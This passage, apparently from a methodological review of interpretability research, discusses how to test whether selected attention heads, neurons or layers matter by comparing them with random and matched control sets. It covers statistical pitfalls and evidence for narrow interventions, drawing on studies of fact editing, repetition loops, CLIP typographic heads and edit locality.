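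The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most other layers. If facts were easiest to change where they are stored, edits should have worked best in layers with large tracing effects. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

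These percentages partly reflect ROME's high success rate in almost every layer. It averaged 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from failures in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The results were nearly identical when the analysis included only facts with tracing effects concentrated in a few layers.

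The relationship was strongest when the editing task resembled tracing, with the model trained to produce the correct answer from the noised name. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

Their explanation is that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing shows where the information is during normal processing, which may differ from where an edit can change the answer. They still credit tracing with helping to reveal that feed-forward blocks matter at the last token of the subject's name. ROME also works better at that token than at others. Tracing was therefore a useful guide to the token and the type of block, but not to the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

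Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues later found the same kind of mismatch in a different behaviour (*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, 2026). Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck repeating one answer when they write long lists, such as the 88 constellations. When the researchers removed layers one at a time from one of these models, E2B, layers 13 to 15 had the largest effects on the repeated word, but the most effective edit changed neurons in layers 10 and 12. They suggest that the later layers commit the model to the next repeated word, whereas an earlier edit can affect whether it enters the loop.

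### Choosing the replacements

Suppose that removing any head in layers 10 to 15 of a 32-layer model lowers accuracy by 2 points, removing any other head lowers it by 0.2 points, and the losses add up. Removing ten selected heads from layers 10 to 15 would lower accuracy by 20 points, while removing ten random heads from the whole model would lower it by about 5. The selected heads would seem unusually important, although removing any ten heads from those layers would have the same effect. We could detect this by comparing the selected heads with random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer.

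Each type of control rules out a different explanation.

| Replacement components | Explanation ruled out if the selected set wins |
|---|---|
| From any layer | Any set of this size would work as well |
| From the same layers | Any components in these layers would work as well |
| From the same layers, with similar measured features | Those features are enough to explain the effect |

Stricter matching is not always better. If the replacements closely resemble the selected heads, they may do the same job, and the selected set could fail to beat them even though it affects the model's behavior. This would mean that the mechanism includes more heads than the researchers selected, not that the selected heads are irrelevant.

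Excluding the selected components from the pool of replacements, as several of the studies below do, also causes a statistical problem. If researchers select half of the heads in a layer, every replacement set is the other half. Under the component null, the selected half has a 50% chance of being the better one, and if it is, it beats all 200 "random" sets and gets a p-value of 0.005.

The table gives the false-positive rate of a test that should have a rate of 5%. The calculation assumes that components' effects add up and that the totals for different sets are roughly normally distributed.

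| Share of the pool selected | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% |

Drawing replacements from the whole pool, including the selected components, keeps the rate at 5%.

### Two hundred matched sets

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) uses the strictest matching of the studies discussed here. It examines a temporary error that Pythia models make early in training. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", but for a period these models prefer "John", the repeated name. In the released 160-million-parameter model, accuracy in choosing between the two names falls to 31.7%.

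To find heads that cause the error, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one head at a time. They kept a head if this raised both the probability of the correct name and its lead over two wrong names, the repeated one and one that was not in the prompt. This criterion depends only on the signs of the effects, and 21 of the model's 144 heads met it. If the effects were noise that was symmetric around zero, we would expect at least a quarter of the heads, or 36, to pass unless the two measures tended to disagree. The number selected is therefore no evidence that these heads are special.

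Dahiya and Blondin compared the selected heads with 200 control sets of the same size. On new prompts, they replaced the outputs of the heads in each set, selected or control, with their averages from prompts without a repeated name. Each control head came from the same layer as its selected counterpart and resembled it on six features: its attention to three name positions, the size of its output, how strongly it promoted the repeated name, and how well it distinguished the identity of the first name it read.

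The figures below show how much each replacement increased the correct name's lead in the model's raw scores. A second 160-million-parameter model, trained separately, had 12 selected heads.

| Model | Lead over | Selected set | Range of 200 matched sets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | repeated name | 1.092 | −0.023 to 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Released | both wrong names | 0.410 | −0.023 to 0.054 | 0.005 |
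| Separately trained | repeated name | 0.319 | −0.007 to 0.316 | 0.005 |
| Separately trained | both wrong names | 0.240 | −0.016 to 0.250 | 0.015 |

In the released model, no matched set came close to the selected set. In the separately trained model, the selected set only just beat the best matched set on the lead over the repeated name, and it was at the 99th percentile on the other measure. Both selected sets have the lowest p-value possible with 200 matched sets on the first measure, so only the ranges show how different the two results are.

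Dahiya and Blondin selected every head that passed the original screen and excluded those heads from the controls, so the matched sets contained only heads that had failed. In two layers of the released model, they had selected four of the 12 heads, leaving eight candidates for four matches, so close matches may not have existed. Heads that had failed individually were also unlikely to do well as a group. Still, the comparison shows that the screen's results hold for new prompts and that the six features do not explain them. For the separately trained model, correcting for the exclusion under the previous table's assumptions would raise the p-value from 0.015 to about 0.03.

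### When 20 random sets are too few

The minimum p-value becomes a problem when researchers test several selections at once. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) compared ways of finding heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, by their attention to the region a question was about. Varying the type of question, the tokens whose attention they measured, and the image collection gave them 12 lists of 100 heads. Each list had 20 random control sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the list.

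One test prevented the heads from attending to the image and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. The effect was this decrease minus the decrease for an image that did not show the answer. Seven of the 12 lists had a larger effect than all 20 of their control sets, but the lowest p-value possible with 20 sets is 1/21, or 0.048. After correction for 12 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, for any result to be significant, which requires at least 239 control sets.

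Kadir and Sonntag therefore retested two of the lists with 250 control sets each. Both lists beat every control set, giving corrected p-values of 12/251, or 0.048. Blocking the selected heads reduced the probability of a correct answer by 0.116 and 0.126 on their measure, while the control sets averaged almost zero with a standard deviation of 0.007. The selected sets were therefore 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average control. They had missed significance earlier only because there were too few controls.

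A head that attends strongly to images might matter more when it loses access to them, whatever it does with the information, so Kadir and Sonntag also drew controls with similar levels of attention to images. None of the effects disappeared. The matching was imperfect, since the selected sets attended to images three to six times as much as the layer-matched ones, and a layer can run out of similar heads. Blocking the 100 heads with the most attention to images gave a more convincing result. The effect was −0.002, so strong attention to images is not enough to make a set of heads necessary.

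The same lists failed a different test, in which Kadir and Sonntag showed the model four images in a grid and forced the heads to attend to either the correct image or a wrong one. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer differed between the two conditions. None of the 12 lists did significantly better than its layer-matched controls, with uncorrected p-values from 0.14 to 1. Individual control sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one could have supported almost any conclusion. Gandikota and Bau's study of gaze heads had used a single random set.

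The strength of the steering may explain this failure. Following the gaze-head study, Kadir and Sonntag added 10,000 to the attention scores of the chosen region, which forces a head to ignore everything else. Adding 3 instead multiplies a position's weight by about 20 relative to unchanged positions. In a small pilot at that strength, the two lists that had passed the blocking test scored 0.87 and 0.79, while their control sets averaged −0.10 and 0.20. Each list beat all five of its control sets, but with only five sets the p-value cannot be below 1/6. Using the same strength for every set makes the comparison fair, but an extreme strength can hide real differences, so it is better to compare the sets at several strengths.

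### Clear wins and mixed results

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, report one of the clearest successes. They asked models questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a Caucasian American presenter for a talk on feng shui, with "either" as a third option. They measured how much less the models favoured "either" when one of the people belonged to the item's culture. They selected two or three attention heads in each of four instruction-tuned models, based on patterns of attention between the people and the cultural item.

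Blocking these heads' attention from the related identity to the item weakened the effect by 12.3% to 23.5%. For each model, Floro and Benedetto repeated this with 100 random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, with a standard deviation of at most 1%, and none of the 400 random sets weakened the effect as much as the selected heads did. Blocking the selected heads in the models' base versions, which had played no part in the selection, also weakened the effect by 9.0% to 17.4%.

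The random heads may have had a disadvantage, however, because blocking a head's attention to the item can do very little if that attention is already near zero. Controls matched on attention would be a harder test. Floro and Benedetto partly address this by keeping the selected heads but blocking their attention from the unrelated identity instead. The effect grew by 5% to 6%, so simply disrupting these heads does not weaken it. But at least three quarters of the effect remained after the main intervention, so most of it must depend on other parts of the model.

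The repetition loops in Gemma 4 gave more mixed results. Lazaridis and colleagues selected two neurons in E2B, three in E4B, 1,062 in the 31B model and three experts in the 26B model. They tested the edits on new prompts and random seeds, with the models' "thinking" mode on and off. For each model, they also made five random edits that changed the same number of components, in the same layers and in the same way.

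| Model | Loops in 96 responses, before and after | Comparison with five random edits |
|---|---|---|
| E4B | 18 → 2 | better than all five in both modes |
| 31B | 13 → 3 | better than all five with thinking; too few loops to tell without |
| E2B | 6 → 1 | better than all five without thinking; within their range with thinking |
| 26B | 9 → 6 | within their range in both modes |

The selected edit beat all five random edits in four of eight cases. In each case, it would do so by chance one time in six. If the eight cases were independent, the probability of at least four wins would be about 3%. But each model used the same edits in both modes, so the cases aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than that. The evidence is strongest for E4B, where changing three of 430,080 neurons removed most of the loops.

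Lazaridis and colleagues tried different layers, types of change and numbers of components before choosing their final edits, whereas each of these random edits was a single draw. The scores they used to find candidates were also unstable. In E4B, rankings of neurons from different loops on the same prompt had an average correlation of only 0.056. A selected edit's success might therefore come more from the search than from the scores. To separate the two, researchers could start from random candidates, run an equally long search, and test the best edit on the same new prompts.

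Another demanding comparison is to replace the selected components with those chosen by a rival method. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that read text in CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Text in an image can mislead CLIP into classifying a cat as a goose if the picture has the word "Goose" on it. One of their rules selects heads whose score is more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer. If the scores were normally distributed, about 16% of heads would pass, whatever the score measured.

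Liu and colleagues redirected the selected heads' attention away from the image patches and compared the results with those of Dyslexify, an earlier method that uses the same type of intervention but needs labelled images to find the heads. Averaged over five versions of CLIP, the new selection raised accuracy on one set of misleading images from 45.6% to 82.4%, while Dyslexify reached 63.7%. On another set, both methods reached 70.9%. The new selection also reduced accuracy on ordinary images more than Dyslexify did (1.0 points against 0.3), so it may have suppressed more of the model's processing. Comparing the two methods with the same number of heads in each layer would show how much of the gain comes from choosing better heads.

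## Does beating random components make an intervention narrow?

Beating random components does not make an intervention narrow, because the selected components may matter for everything the model does. Suppose that removing five selected heads halves a model's accuracy at arithmetic, while removing five random heads has no effect. The selected heads matter for arithmetic, but removing them might also halve accuracy at reading and translation. A researcher who measured only arithmetic would miss this.

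### Three meanings of "narrow"

Researchers who call an intervention narrow may mean that it alters few components, affects only the target behaviour, or acts on components that carry the target's content, such as the fact or operation needed for the answer. One claim can be true without the others. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) cites earlier work in which a single weight was critical for generating text, so an intervention that alters very little of a model can still affect much more than the target behaviour.

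| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Few components are involved | A list whose length the selection rule did not fix, and a check on whether part of it would be enough |
| Only the target behaviour changes | Measurements of other behaviours on new prompts |
| The components carry the target's content | An exchange of their activations between inputs with different content |

A comparison with random components provides no evidence that an intervention is narrow. The random sets are the same size as the selected one, the test measures only the target behaviour, and removing a component does not show what its activation represented.

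### Touching few components

Even when the list of heads is correct, an intervention can change more than those heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for removing heads from GPT-2 small. An attention block places its heads' outputs side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The code set part of the result to zero after the mixing, so each "removed head" was a slice of all 12 heads' combined output. The correct method sets a head's own output to zero before the mixing. When Huang compared the two methods across the model's 144 heads, the measured effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

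Components also differ greatly in size. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits in five models, including Gemma 2 2B, which they divided into 208 attention heads and 26 feed-forward blocks. With one of their two methods, 93.5% of the components in this model's circuits were feed-forward blocks. A circuit with only 10% of the model's components, or 23, would therefore contain about 21 of the 26 blocks, and removing it would remove most of the model's feed-forward computation.

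### Damage to other tasks

Huang also measured whether selected heads mattered more for the target task than for another task. In the target task, the model reads four unrelated words followed by the first three again, and must predict the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to choose the five heads whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the correct word, then tested them on another 100. The control task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20. The figures below are reductions in log-probability.

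| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Copying | Copying minus arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | 0.139 |
| Random, average | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Random, 5th to 95th percentile | −0.033 to 0.113 | −0.130 to 0.163 |
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.078 |

On copying, the selected heads beat all 1,000 random sets and all 1,000 layer-matched sets. But judging from the figures, removing them also reduced the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27, two thirds of the damage to copying. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the heads still clearly beat both kinds of control on copying, while the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 and its p-value rose to 0.274.

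In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 out of a total effect of 0.586, with a p-value of 0.001. The same procedure therefore found heads with a selective effect in DistilGPT2 but not reliably in the larger model. Comparing them with random heads on copying alone could not have shown this, because the p-value for that comparison was 0.001 in both models.

Arithmetic is a weak control here because neither model solved any problems even before Huang removed heads. Accuracy was already zero, so it could not show whether removing the heads harmed arithmetic. Log-probability can still fall, but it is unclear how much that matters for sums the model always gets wrong. A task that the model performs well, but not perfectly, would be a better control.

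Li and Subramani compared six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. They scored components with two fast methods of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the top 10% of components, and the task's circuit consisted of the components on at least half of these lists. They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on every task with new examples. Their specificity gap for task A is

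accuracy lost on A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit

They also built circuits from individual neurons.

| Measure | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Share of one example's list in the task circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Share of one example's list in the task circuit, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |

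Removing circuits of heads and blocks found with EAP-IG reduced accuracy far more than removing random components. The difference averaged 56% of the model's original accuracy. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with a gap of only 0.7 points. The comparison with random components was also unfair in Gemma, because Li and Subramani drew controls of the same type from outside the circuit. If a circuit contains 21 of the 26 blocks, only five are left to draw from.

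The circuits of heads and blocks for different tasks also overlapped heavily. With EAP-IG, two tasks' circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The index for neuron circuits was at most 0.19 in any model, except between the two sets of science questions (0.35 to 0.56). In the Gemma models, the index for heads and blocks was between 0.62 and 1.00, but much of this overlap is unavoidable. Any two lists of 21 blocks out of 26 must share at least 16, which gives an index of at least 0.62. The damage to other tasks is therefore better evidence of shared function than the overlap is.

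The scoring method affected the lists more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, less than half the index for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

Neuron circuits were much more specific, but each covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example. So they may be good places to disrupt a task but may not explain how the model performs most instances of it. One exception was the neuron circuit for indirect object identification, since removing it did not affect accuracy on that task. Among heads and blocks, the exception was addition. Those that were not in the other task's circuit were fairly specific, since removing them destroyed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

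Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable interpretation, in which models perform many tasks with the same reusable operations. The overlap would then reflect how the model works rather than a failure of the search. This may be right, but removing the shared components would still not be a narrow intervention.

### Heads that attend to the right place

Another way to choose heads is by their attention, on the assumption that a head that attends to the relevant word helps the model use it. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested this assumption in three models with about a billion active parameters each. In one task, the prompt says where two people live and then asks about one of them. Xu replaced the outputs of the five heads in Pythia 1B that attended most selectively to the correct city with their averages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 86%, while doing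 the same to random heads from the same layers lowered it by 8 points. The selected heads had a much larger effect than random ones, but they were making the model worse at the task.

Four of the five heads mainly attended to the first token of the prompt, as many heads do on any text. After Xu excluded such heads, ablating the new top five lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same exclusion did not work in OLMo 1B, where it discarded heads that helped with the task, so Xu recommends ablating each selected head separately.

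In a third model, OLMoE, eight heads that attend to the previous token affected several tasks. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 58 points on continuing sequences such as the days of the week, 38 points on the task about cities, and 6 points on choosing a later year. It raised accuracy by 26 points on indirect object identification. A researcher who tested only the first task might have concluded that the heads were specific to sequences.

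A large effect can also be typical of a whole layer. In OLMo, the five heads selected for continuing sequences were all in the first layer, and ablating them reduced accuracy from 80.5% to zero. But ablating five other heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so the drop from ablating the selected heads was only about 1.3 standard deviations larger than average.

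### Side effects that the usual scores miss

Measuring other behaviours doesn't help show that an intervention is narrow if the measure barely responds to changes. Papers on editing facts usually report a locality score, which is meant to show whether the edited model still answers unrelated questions as it did before. But this score is often the share of questions on which the model gives a reference answer, or assigns it a higher probability than the answer the edit introduced.

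In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested these scores by making 2,000 edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The editing method includes a penalty for disturbing other knowledge, and they varied the strength of this penalty by a factor of 10,000. They compared the usual scores with the share of unrelated questions on which the model's most likely next token stayed the same.

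| Penalty | Gives the reference answer | Prefers the reference answer | Same most likely token as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Strongest | 22.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Usual | 23.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| Weakest | 23.0% | 87.1% | 74.1% |

The two usual scores varied by less than 3 points, and the edited models gave the reference answer slightly more often than the original model. But at the usual setting, the edits changed the most likely next token for almost a quarter of the questions, and on a second dataset for more than half.

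The usual scores are insensitive partly because the reference answers often differ from what the model said in the first place. On the second dataset, an automatic judge found that only 33% of the unedited model's answers agreed with the reference, and even these almost never used exactly the same words. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the model with its earlier self. One of their measures takes the k most likely next tokens before and after the edit:

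overlap = number of tokens on both lists / k

This measure has the opposite weakness, because it counts harmless changes of wording as side effects. It also covers only the first token of each answer. It is better for detecting a change than for judging whether the change is harmful.

A control test also needs enough questions to detect damage. Suppose an edit changes whether the model is right on 10% of control questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses. With 200 independent questions, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is about ±4.4 points, so a finding of "no significant damage" is consistent with a loss of 4 points. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 3,800 questions. A non-significant difference is therefore weak evidence of a narrow effect, and reporting the largest loss the data allow is more informative.

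### Swapping the content

Even if an intervention affects only the target task, the selected components might supply something that every instance of the task needs, such as a signal that supports the answer format, rather than the content of a particular answer. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with a content swap, in which they replace a component's activation with the activation from another input instead of removing it.

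Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied how the model Qwen3-0.6B chooses between two possible capitals of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the preference by 24%. But swapping in their activations from another question changed almost nothing, even when that question had a different correct option.

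If a is a neuron's activation on one question and m is its average over the other questions, then

a = m + (a − m)

Setting the neuron to zero removes both the constant term and the term that depends on the question, whereas a swap replaces only the second. For these neurons, the second term was typically about 0.12 and the whole activation about 2.53, so nearly all of the effect of zeroing came from removing a constant signal. Yavuz had chosen the neurons by the effect of zeroing them, which favours neurons with large constant activations.

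Yavuz found more specific neurons with questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

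The table shows how much of the correct answer's lead over the intermediate answer disappeared. A loss above 100% means that the model ranked the intermediate answer above the correct one.

| Intervention | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from the question's own first step | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Activations from an unrelated two-step question | 85% | 92% | 85% |
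| The same neurons used for other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

The bottom row shows that each group of neurons is closely tied to its own question. But the middle row suggests that about half of the effect comes from disrupting the correct answer, since unrelated activations are enough to produce it.

Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the Lion King question, between four and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Success with 12 neurons therefore does not mean that all 12 are necessary or that no others would work.

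A similar control is useful when researchers copy activations from one stage of a model's work to another. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied how models explain answers they gave because of a misleading hint. Each prompt stated that an expert had chosen a wrong option, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. Eftekharizadeh then copied activations from the prompt that produced the answer into the model as it began to explain it.

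Copying these states shifted the model's predictions by 0.194, which might suggest that the explanation uses the hint. But states from a prompt whose hint named a different wrong option shifted them by 0.189. The part that depends on the hint is the difference between the two effects:

specific effect = effect with the original hint − effect with a different hint

In a version that also matched prompt length, this difference was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). Almost all of the shift came from inserting states from another run, regardless of the hint they contained.

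Even a control that resembles the model's activations may be too easy to beat. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted very accurately which option the hint had named. Removing it affected the explanation more than removing a random direction drawn to match the activations' covariance. But removing a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled hint labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect. In another model, a swap along the fitted direction had a larger effect than both kinds of control, but the edit was about 3 times as large as one control and 12 times as large as the other, so its size could explain the result.

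Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the failed tests did not establish a specific effect. The explanation might still depend on the hint through components or directions that the experiments did not change.

### Moving an operation to another prompt

Quirke's experiments included a stricter test of the selected heads. If a head carries an instruction to add, copying its activation into a subtraction prompt might make the model add. Quirke first looked for selective heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates, times and facts. A head's selectivity was the damage to the target kind of question minus the largest damage to any other kind. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and kind of question, the five selected heads had a clearly selective effect.

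This count is hard to interpret on its own. If the six kinds of question were exchangeable, about one head in six would have a positive score, or 131 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B. The top five would therefore always look somewhat selective on the prompts used to choose them. However, many of the differences were large, and the selected sets were unusual in the cases that Quirke checked against random sets.

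Whether an intervention looks narrow also depends on how damage is measured. Removing Qwen's five arithmetic heads reduced the log-probability of correct answers by 0.364 on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 on any other kind of problem. But when Quirke counted exact answers on a larger set of problems, the effect was no longer selective, with losses of 9.2 points on arithmetic and up to 10 points on the other kinds, mostly on questions about time.

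Quirke removed five heads from Qwen, which did nearly four times as much damage to questions about adding and subtracting hours as to any other kind. Restoring the most important head's original output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it. These questions therefore seemed a promising case for copying activations between prompts. Copying this head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but copying between prompts that asked for the same operation raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying something from the other prompt, but the effect was not specific to addition.

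Quirke ran the full set of copying tests in about 8 of 15 combinations, leaving out facts, and none produced a clean transfer. The heads may still carry an instruction for the task, because the receiving prompt explicitly asks for another operation, and that request, if strong, may override the copied instruction. A vector known to represent a task raised Qwen's success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite task.

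### Selection as a search heuristic

Researchers can reply that they use a criterion only to find candidates, and that the real test is whether the edit works. On this view, a high pass rate slows the search but does not invalidate the result. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 heads are useful, and that a sign criterion accepts all of them and half of the others. The criterion raises the share of useful heads from 2% to only 3.9%, but it cuts the number of heads to test from 1,000 to 510.

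This is a good defence if the final test uses prompts that were not used in the search, including in the comparison of the 510 candidates. The test also has to cover other behaviours, with measures that would detect a change in them.

An edit that passes can be useful and narrow in effect without localizing anything. If adding a steering vector at a randomly chosen head makes a model more truthful and leaves its other answers almost unchanged, it doesn't matter to a user that many other heads would have worked just as well. Wang and Veitch's successful edits at random heads show that such edits can make a model more truthful, although they did not set out to test whether its other answers stay almost unchanged.

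Under this defence, the evidence of a narrow effect covers only the kinds of prompt tested, because a researcher who doesn't know what the selected components do can't predict which other behaviours depend on them. An edit tested on trivia and grammar might still damage translation, so the control prompts should resemble the range of tasks people will use the model for.

### What each result permits researchers to say

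Huang ranks claims about components from weakest to strongest: correlation, the presence of readable information, an effect of intervention, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanism. By this standard, the result for GPT-2 small shows that the intervention has an effect but does not establish a specific causal contribution. The table applies the same idea to the tests in this section.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
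|---|---|
| 20 heads met the selection criterion | "We intervened on 20 heads." |
| They beat matched controls on new prompts | "These heads affect the target behaviour more than similar heads do." |
| They also damage the target more than the control tasks, by a wider margin than random sets do | "The effect is selective relative to these control tasks." |
| Other outputs barely change on a broad set of new prompts | "The edit is narrow in effect on these kinds of prompt." |
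| Activations from another input move the answer towards that input's content, and control donors do not | "In these prompts, the heads carry content that the model uses." |
| The copied activations also work in different contexts | "The heads carry this content in a reusable form." |

A result lower in the table does not imply those above it. An edit can have narrow effects even if editing random heads would have worked equally well. A researcher could then recommend the edit but not claim that the chosen heads were special. Heads can also carry content that the model uses for several tasks, so a successful content swap does not show that removing them is safe.
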